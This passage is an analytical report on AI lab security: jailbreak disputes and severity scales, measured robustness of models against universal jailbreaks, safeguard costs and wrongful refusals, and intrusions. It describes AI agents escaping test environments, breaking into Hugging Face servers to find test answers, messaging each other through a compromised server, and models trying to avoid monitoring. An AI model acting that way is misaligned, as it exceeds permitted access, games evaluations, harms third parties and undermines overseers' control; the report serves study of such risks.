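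Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said government testers found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

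Sceptics can point out that doubling the staff did not stop outsiders from finding a gap in the first days after release. But the gap was narrow. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June, and Anthropic closed the reported gap in under three weeks once it gave the problem its full attention. One downside of the fix was more refusals for ordinary programmers, which would not appear in any security budget.

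### Why observers disagreed about its severity

Few of the people who argued about the jailbreak had seen the evidence. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She considered the behaviour ordinary defensive work that Anthropic could not remove without making the model worse at repairing software. About a hundred security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not yet read the report. Although their letter is good evidence that other models can find flaws, it is weak evidence about what Amazon discovered.

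The behaviour is useful to both attackers and defenders. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for targets. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. One told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. This official may have worried less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what else someone could get from a stronger model by similar means. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion with the company.

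Most of those involved had other interests. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was fighting the administration in court over a Pentagon decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason to keep quiet. That makes its warning somewhat more credible, but it does not make the finding more severe.

The two sides also applied different standards. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release, and argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied across the industry. If every model has some gap, the official's complaint applies to every laboratory, and regulators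 need a way to tell serious gaps from minor ones.

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure counts as informational regardless of the other three. One of Anthropic's examples is a model that reveals Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

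By this standard, Amazon's finding was minor, because weaker models could do the same. Someone who asks whether Fable 5's safeguards blocked what they should have would say they failed. Anthropic responds that it deliberately set the filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak only got through requests within that margin.

Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to repair one model, since a repair does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But under this measure, a jailbreak of one laboratory's model is rated less severe once another laboratory releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, although the public is no safer. If both models give the same dangerous help, each laboratory can truthfully say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, and neither has much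 reason to act first.

A common rating system would not solve this by itself. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed. CNAS recommends that the government also reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models across the industry. This could identify every laboratory with the same weakness, so that all of them could be required to fix it together.

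## Does more effort make models harder to jailbreak?

In tests, some models give way to jailbreaks within minutes, while others withstand hours of expert work or more than a thousand different attacks. Such large differences suggest that attackers can't cancel out whatever a laboratory adds to its safeguards. It is harder to show that effort causes the differences, because laboratories don't publish what they spend on safeguards.

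### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures a model's robustness by how long the institute's experts need to break it. They look for a universal jailbreak that makes the model answer forbidden questions about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards. They have found one in every system they have tested.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. Experts broke the earlier one in 10 minutes because a publicly known attack still worked on it. The later one took them more than 7 hours, and they had to develop a new attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the same testing programme, gives two more comparisons.

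| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

UK AISI gives a single time for each model, 10 minutes for the first and 7 hours for the second, and luck affects how soon anyone finds an attack. If two models were equally hard to break, and testers were as likely to succeed in one minute as in any other, the second would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in one of every 43 such pairs, and at least ten times as long in one of every 11. So the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. UK AISI also picked this pair as an example of progress, which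 makes a fluke somewhat more likely.

The 10-minute result mostly shows that the developer had not blocked one known attack. A few days' work might have blocked it and raised the attack time from minutes to hours. A fortyfold increase in attack time therefore doesn't mean the developer put in forty times the effort.

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", partly because testers improve too. Whenever developers made progress, the institute's team developed more sophisticated attacks. If the testers were better when they attacked the later model, robustness improved by more than the attack times suggest. Automation makes later comparisons harder still. In February 2026 UK AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an hour of expert time now achieves more than it did in 2025.

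### Davies's explanation

Davies infers that the gains came from the companies' effort and targeted investment, and not mainly from models becoming more intelligent. Davies bases this on the weak link between capability and robustness, differences within a single model, and what the institute knows about the companies' work.

The evidence on capability comes from a public competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. The institute compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on the model succeeded. More capable models were slightly more robust, but differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

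Commercial testing supports the same conclusion. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a network security company, found that the average performance of leading models was between roughly 38 and 53 per cent in July 2026. The models' security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.

This is good evidence that capability alone doesn't make a model robust. It is weaker evidence that effort matters, because nobody measured effort and many other things could explain the remaining 90 per cent. The competition also differed from the timed tests, so its modest trend can't be compared directly with the fortyfold gap. A science test may also miss the abilities that help a model notice manipulation.

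How a company sets up a model can also matter a great deal. Cisco tested 15 models and found that the success rate of attacks spread over several messages was about 45 percentage points lower for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on than with it off. Turning on reasoning takes a single setting, but it uses extra computing power every time the model answers.

The comparison within one model is stronger evidence, because the developer, release date and general capability are the same. The model took about 30 times as long to jailbreak for biological misuse as for other harms. Davies attributes this to dedicated work on biology, and companies do build filters for that subject alone. But UK AISI says subjects with few harmless uses may also be easier to defend. A filter can block detailed questions about spreading a pathogen without annoying many customers, whereas a filter for hacking would also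 block ordinary programmers. Part of the 30-fold gap may therefore be due to the subject rather than the extra work.

UK AISI says that differences between developers usually come from how much effort and resource each company has put into building, testing and deploying its defences. The institute is well placed to judge because it has worked closely with OpenAI and Anthropic on their safeguards. However, it is also judging work it took part in, and it has published no staff numbers or budgets that would let others check its claim. It says the differences also depend on whether a company chooses to put its best safeguards on a given model. For example, a company could have excellent filters but leave them off a cheaper product.

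### Tests in which only the defence changed

A more direct test is to take one model, add a defence, and attack it again. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Adding filters to the inputs and outputs of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the success rate of a large set of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Nothing else about the model changed, so the filters must have caused the drop. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and a person who adapted to the filters would have succeeded more often.

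OpenAI's work with UK AISI in 2025 did involve attackers who adapted to the defenses. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how UK AISI began attacking prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards in May, then attacked again after OpenAI strengthened them. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5's release in August. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by retraining its filters and to others by correcting product settings that let harmful content through without triggering moderation.

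The institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, its experts needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many warnings while developing one. An ordinary user who set off as many would probably be banned before finding one. The experts had advantages that ordinary users lack, including an exemption from bans and access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models.

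This is the best public evidence that sustained work on one company's safeguards improves them, because each repair fixed a weakness that testers had just found. But the account comes from OpenAI itself and doesn't report how long attacks took at the start and end of the work. The products also changed during that time.

OpenAI's wider testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. If testers cost $200 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $1 million, or less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average day in the third quarter of 2026. The cost of testers is therefore unlikely to stop a frontier laboratory from doing this. It may be harder to get enough time from people who can find such flaws and engineers who can fix them before a release.

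### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

The British institute does not name the models in its timed comparisons, but FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) does. FAR.AI tested leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI with the same attacks in June and July 2026. The attacks were 1,000 random combinations of common jailbreak methods and 500 more that an experienced tester put together by hand.

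Timm and colleagues called an attack universal if it passed three rounds in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, or cyber. The attack had to succeed on at least half of 8 harmful requests, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 75 per cent of the domain's full set of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of a universal jailbreak by random search |
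|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 on average |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 on average |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound of about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound of about $14,200 |

Each average is the amount the testers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each implies total spending of about $3,700. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have no average because the testers found no universal jailbreaks for either model.

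Timm and colleagues found no working jailbreak for these two models, so they estimated how common one could be and still be missed. If 3 in every 1,000 random attacks worked, a search of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5 per cent of the time. They can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would need at least 333 attempts on average to find one. Multiplying by the cost of testing each attack gives a lower bound of about $14,200 on the average cost of finding a jailbreak.

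The bound applies to the average cost, so some attackers could succeed for much less. Even if the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of success within the first $1,420. The bound also depends on how many attacks the testers tried. If they had tried 2,000 random attacks and still found nothing, it would have roughly doubled, even though the models would have been no harder to jailbreak. The real average cost could be slightly above $14,200 or far above it.

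Comparing $14,200 with $58 also overstates the known gap, because the two figures measure different things. For a fairer comparison, Timm and colleagues estimated what a careful attacker would pay for a single jailbreak, including the cost of checking that it works reliably. Outside biology, the estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On that basis, the two strongest models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini.

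All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Anyone else would have to build them or do without, so the figures are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### Progress confined to biology

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, including the two that did badly in other domains. The announcement of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, misleadingly says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The full report records no universal jailbreak of that model in biology by either method.

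Resistance to jailbreaks can improve in one domain without improving in others, as it did between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 or more. Random search also found more overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3. A general gain in intelligence or caution should have helped in every domain, so xAI probably did something specific about biology. The ten jailbreaks may have been variations on a few ideas, in which case a small fix could have stopped them all.

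This fits Davies's explanation and also shows the risk of judging a company by one domain. A government that tested only biological misuse would have recorded excellent progress at xAI and missed the lack of improvement on explosives and cyberattacks.

### Weaknesses in the FAR.AI results

Four developers are too few to establish that spending explains robustness, and FAR.AI has no spending data for any of them. If two of the four spent far more on safeguards than the others, there would be a one in six chance that they were the two whose models resisted jailbreaking, even if spending made no difference. Anthropic and OpenAI also share other practices, such as letting the British institute attack their safeguards repeatedly, and these could matter as much as spending.

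Reasoning settings can't explain why Grok and Gemini did worse than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, but they ran Grok and Gemini at the highest reasoning level available and screened the other two at a medium level. The previous versions from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks, which makes a lucky result for one release less likely.

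An automated grader decided whether each answer was harmful. When the FAR.AI team checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the grader had missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of the safe answers. If it missed jailbreaks at that rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent and fall short of the 75 per cent threshold.

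In biology, the grader missed a third of the successes. At that rate even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67 per cent, so measurement error may partly explain the absence of universal jailbreaks there. Measurement error cannot be the whole explanation, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass.

The grader's mistakes probably don't explain the strongest models' clean results. The team read 100 randomly chosen answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a slightly older model, and after a second review found no successful jailbreaks.

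Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would count as jailbroken. They cite recent research finding that capable models keep their abilities when jailbroken, so this omission probably matters less than it once did.

The most serious omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left these out because they cost much more to run, but say that such attacks can work particularly well on the most robust models. Cisco's tests suggest how much this could change the results. Against GPT-5.4, attacks in a single message succeeded 2.74 per cent of the time, and attacks over several messages 24.68 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2.19 and 11.16 per cent. The strongest models may therefore be much easier to break than their zeros suggest,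 although the weaker models could be easier to break as well.

### Whether known defences would close the gap

FAR.AI turned its tests into the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already provide, though meeting the standard does not guarantee that a model is secure.

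The standard relies on the claim that every weakness the testers found belongs to a class of attack that already has a defence. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering inputs and outputs independently, and training the model to put the developer's rules above a user's instructions. They also want companies to test combinations of attacks, so that one layer of defence can stop attacks that another misses. Other developers have described these methods publicly and use them in products.

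The success of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models makes this claim plausible, but FAR.AI did not test it by adding the defences to Grok or Gemini and repeating the attacks. A filter that works well on one model might need months of adjustment on another. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of work. Anthropic deployed its filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent that July. A company starting now might need less time because it could copy the published methods and avoid some of the mistakes, but it would lack its competitors' year of attack reports and corrections.

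If the claim is right, the four companies differ mainly in what they chose to do, and the two that are behind are not held back by a lack of scientific knowledge. That supports the critics who say laboratories could defend their models better today. But the claim is only about the gap between the weakest and strongest safeguards, and copying Anthropic would not help a company against an attack that Anthropic can't stop either.

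### Models released since July 2026

Later results from xAI are consistent with the idea that a company can close the gap quickly. Grok 4.7 High scored 93.31 for security and ranked third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, compared with 16.25 for Grok 4.3 in July. xAI has not attributed the increase to more staff or money. "High" presumably refers to the reasoning setting, so some of the improvement may come from letting the model think for longer.

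OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to succeed against Astra, compared with 2.4 against Sol. The company attributes the gain to new training techniques and further investment in the model's own refusals. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model.

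Comparing models on fixed jailbreak tests can overstate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts in its fixed tests came from attacker models instructed to beat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. OpenAI reduced the risk that Astra had been trained to the test by taking half the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against adaptive attackers over several messages. OpenAI ran all these tests on the model without the filters used in the product.

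Gray Swan's tracker compares models from different companies by estimating the chance that a single attempt to get prohibited help will succeed. In November 2026, Gray Swan published results for three new models.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model is still two to four times easier to break than OpenAI's on this measure, but the gap is much smaller than in FAR.AI's test. Google may have caught up somewhat. The tests also measure different things, since one successful attempt is much easier to get than a jailbreak that works on three quarters of all requests. In a public competition that Gray Swan held the same month, success rates across 24 models ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

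A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if an attacker can retry freely. At the rates for biological misuse, and again assuming independent attempts, someone who tried 100 times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 99.8 per cent chance against Gemini 4 Neon. The difference between the models matters mainly if a company notices repeated attempts and closes the account, which is why OpenAI and UK AISI counted the warnings their tests set off. A laboratory could therefore gain more from an investigator who acts on those warnings than from another small improvement in refusals.

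Any of these numbers can go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores change from day to day, evidently because companies keep adjusting their filters. According to GovAI's technical report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. A company can therefore truthfully cite whichever test makes its latest model look best.

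### What strong safeguards cost to run

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers required extra computing that raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. A laboratory that spent $3 billion a quarter on serving customers would pay an extra $711 million a quarter, more than twice the entire security budget of the hypothetical laboratory compared with ordinary firms earlier.

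Further research made filtering much cheaper. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer version that adds about 1 per cent to costs, or $30 million a quarter in the same example. It runs a check that uses little computing power on every conversation, and sends only the suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. So the cost of running safeguards depends heavily on earlier research, and a laboratory that spends less on filtering than its competitor may have better filters.

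Monitoring AI agents can still take a lot of compute. OpenAI says that checking Astra's tool use for unauthorised actions has a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. This monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model, not jailbreaks, but it uses chips that could otherwise be used to check for jailbreaks.

Filters also wrongly refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's first filters raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, and the newer ones refuse about 0.05 per cent of requests. On a service with a billion harmless requests a day, this improvement would reduce wrongful refusals from 3.8 million to 500,000. Because dangerous requests are so rare, even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless ones. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a filter that catches every dangerous request and wrongly refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless ones would block about 50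 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

The burden falls unevenly, because most people never ask about viruses or software flaws, while a biologist or security engineer may do so all day. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt work not directly related to cybersecurity. Yet Astra's system card reports fewer needless refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol, along with safer answers to harmful requests. These can both be true because OpenAI tested the model alone for the card, while the filters around it can also block customers' requests. OpenAI limits the friction by applying a stricter refusal policy only to accounts it considers higher risk.

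A robustness measure that ignores these refusals would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything, since that model would be impossible to jailbreak. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives more weight to the former. The weight affects how models rank. If refusals of harmful requests counted double, a model that refused 99 per cent of harmful requests and answered 80 per cent of harmless ones would score the same as one that managed 90 and 98 per cent. A company worried about a pandemic would prefer the first model, even though most of its customers would prefer the second.

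## Does more effort prevent theft and intrusion?

Testers can attack a model's safeguards thousands of times and count how often they succeed, but nobody can do the same for theft. Laboratories hire people to try to break in but rarely publish the results. Serious attempts by intelligence services are few and secret. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the laboratory may never notice the theft.

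The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of good security, because it would be fairly likely with or without better security. Suppose five laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance per year of having a model stolen, and they notice half of all thefts. The chance of three years without a known theft at any of them is 46 per cent. If better security halved the annual risk to 5 per cent, that chance would rise to 68 per cent.

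Outsiders also cannot tell how secure a lab is from the effort it puts into security. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run for security work shows that it was willing to give up time for protection, but not how well the protection works. The remaining evidence comes from known incidents and from ordinary companies, which suffer enough breaches for researchers to study statistically.

### Break-ins by outsiders

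In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to a New York Times report carried in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public. Fortune (2024) reported that they did not inform the FBI either, and that the hacker was apparently not working for a foreign government. Aschenbrenner responded with a memo warning the board that OpenAI was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

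The published accounts don't explain how the hacker got into OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell whether a larger security budget would have prevented the breach. OpenAI could probably have limited the loss without spending much by keeping its most sensitive technical discussions in smaller groups, though this would have made it harder for researchers to learn from each other. The public heard about the breach more than a year later, and only because two people spoke to a newspaper anonymously.

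In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One member was a contractor for another company, which partly explains how the group got in, according to Fortune (2026). The group used the model regularly, but reportedly not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

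Anthropic's August risk report appears to describe the same episode. The security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, says contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had reached the weights or customer data.

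So the model was exposed for more than 200 times as long as Anthropic took to respond, and a faster response would have made almost no difference. Anthropic needed to stop a labelling contractor's key from opening its most restricted model, or at least to notice when it did. Limiting each account to what its user needs is a standard precaution, but someone has to apply it to every supplier and check it again whenever a new model appears, and more staff might have helped with that.

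*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two other lapses at Anthropic that involved no attacker. In March 2026, a misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. A second person checking each publication might have caught both at little cost.

Attackers also reached OpenAI through a supplier in May 2026. They compromised TanStack, a widely used open-source software library, and the malicious code reached two OpenAI employees' devices. Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices* reports that, according to OpenAI, the intruders entered some of the source code repositories those employees could access and tried to steal credentials. More security staff at OpenAI could not have protected TanStack's systems. They could perhaps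 have delayed installing new versions of outside software until others had inspected them, but this would also delay fixes. Restrictions on what each employee could access limited the damage.

None of these intrusions is known to have exposed model weights. But the list includes only attacks that somebody noticed, so it probably underrepresents skilled intruders. The attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop are the least likely to appear on it.

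### Break-ins by the laboratories' own models

OpenAI's own AI agents carried out the best-documented intrusion from inside a laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

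These agents already had access to part of OpenAI's network, and they were trying to pass a test, not steal a model. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how easily an outsider could get into OpenAI, but it does show how the company responded to an intruder already inside its research network. The agents worked through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and used it as an improvised message board.

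| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | An internal team noticed forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory and scanned the network | Investigated an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline |
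| 7 July | | Resumed cyber tests after making repairs |
| 8–13 July | Found another flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Gained wider control of OpenAI's research systems | Investigated a new alert, connected it to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

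OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, and responders discovered that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but the test continued. When testing resumed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledged that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That admission was the main point of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* also reported that the company could have reacted sooner.

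A rule to stop any test in which an agent exceeds its permissions would have delayed some of OpenAI's research, but it would not have required a new monitoring system. Still, the crucial alert is easy to pick out in hindsight. If responders had seen hundreds of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, their decision in June would look more reasonable.

Other measures would have cost more. OpenAI's products have an automatic system that reviews agents' actions, but the company did not use it in these tests. When OpenAI later ran the system on records from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. Using it on every test would take computing power. OpenAI also needed stronger independent layers of defence, because some of the flaws in Artifactory were previously unknown, so no patch existed. On 19 July, however, agents exploited a Linux flaw that was already public. Faster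 patching might have stopped that step, but patching takes staff time.

The incident is worrying for the security of model weights, even though the agents were not trying to steal them. OpenAI took nine days, from 26 June to 5 July, to find that the agents had administrator control of Artifactory, although an alert had led responders to the agents' activity on the second day. The agents were leaving notes for one another on a shared server and eventually overloaded it. A spy who tried to stay hidden could presumably go undetected for longer.

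Anthropic had similar trouble with a test environment run by another company, where a misconfiguration gave Claude models internet access. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which the models then gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic applies the same diagnosis to a separate incident at UK AISI. Testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the problem was what the model did with it.

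Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. If there were no others, the rate was about one in 47,000 runs, and a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of finding one. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no other incidents, and listed this among the questions the company had not fully answered.

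### What "tens of thousands of incidents" means

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the companies' own models behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a test environment or trying to avoid monitoring. The headline called these security incidents, which could be misread as attacks on the laboratories.

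The total includes both failed and successful attempts, in tests and in real-world use. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. The number comes from unnamed sources, who said it could grow.

A count of reported incidents depends heavily on how much a company tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of adversarial tests, where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, the same model would make 1,500 attempts in 100,000 runs and 15,000 in a million. A laboratory that tests more and reads its records more carefully will report more incidents than a careless competitor. The count is good evidence that models often try to get around their restrictions, but it can't show whether laboratories with more security resources suffer fewer break-ins.

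### Why firms that spend more can report more breaches

The same problem affects research on ordinary companies. In *SoK* (2021), a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme show that simple comparisons can link higher security spending, and even installing software updates, to more frequent compromise. They argue that these results are spurious because the comparisons leave out how exposed a firm is and how strongly attackers want to get in.

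For example, suppose a bank faces 100 serious attempts a year and stops each with 99 per cent probability, while a shop faces five and stops each with 95 per cent probability. If the attempts are independent, the bank has a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach a year and the shop a 23 per cent chance. With the shop's defences, the bank would almost certainly suffer a breach. But a researcher who compared only spending and breaches would conclude that security spending was harmful.

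Better detection can have the same effect. Suppose a company suffers ten intrusions a year and notices three. It then hires a larger team, which cuts intrusions to five and notices four. The company is safer, but its recorded intrusions have risen from three to four.

Timing matters too, because many companies buy security after a breach. One study of American hospitals found that those with more security investment had more breaches. Another separated investments made before any breach from those made later, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to be breached afterwards. Gandal, Moore and colleagues summarise both studies in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* and try to account for timing across a whole economy.

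Gandal and colleagues used a compulsory government survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021, which covered 20 security precautions and any cyber attacks the firm had to handle in the past year. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents. To estimate the effect of precautions on incidents, the researchers needed something that had led firms to adopt precautions before the incidents happened. They chose government security guidance issued in 2017, and compared 384 firms that said they had fully implemented it with 609 that knew about it but had implemented it partly or not at all.

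With this method, the relationship reversed. For large firms that sold online and used cloud services, adopting six basic precautions, including two-factor authentication and up-to-date software, cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent. Further precautions also helped. For large firms that used cloud services, having 18 of the 20 precautions instead of 13 cut the estimated chance from 81 to 58 per cent.

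This is some of the best evidence that security effort works, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Firms that fully followed the guidance had 15.8 precautions on average, and 42 per cent of them had an incident. The other firms had 14.7 precautions, and 49 per cent had an incident. If the extra precautions account for the whole difference, each one cuts the chance of an incident by about 6 percentage points, which seems a lot for a firm that already has 15. Firms that follow guidance carefully may also have more careful staff, in which case the estimate overstates the precautions' effect. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and don't assume that firms followed every instruction in a document of more than 140 pages.

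An earlier draft of the study, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), estimated that four basic precautions cut the chance of an incident from 69 to 21 per cent. The effect has the same direction in both versions, but the numbers are quite different. Both versions rely on firms' own reports, and "incident" in the survey includes failed attacks that security staff had to deal with. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident said it had harmed them.

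### Which precautions go with fewer breaches

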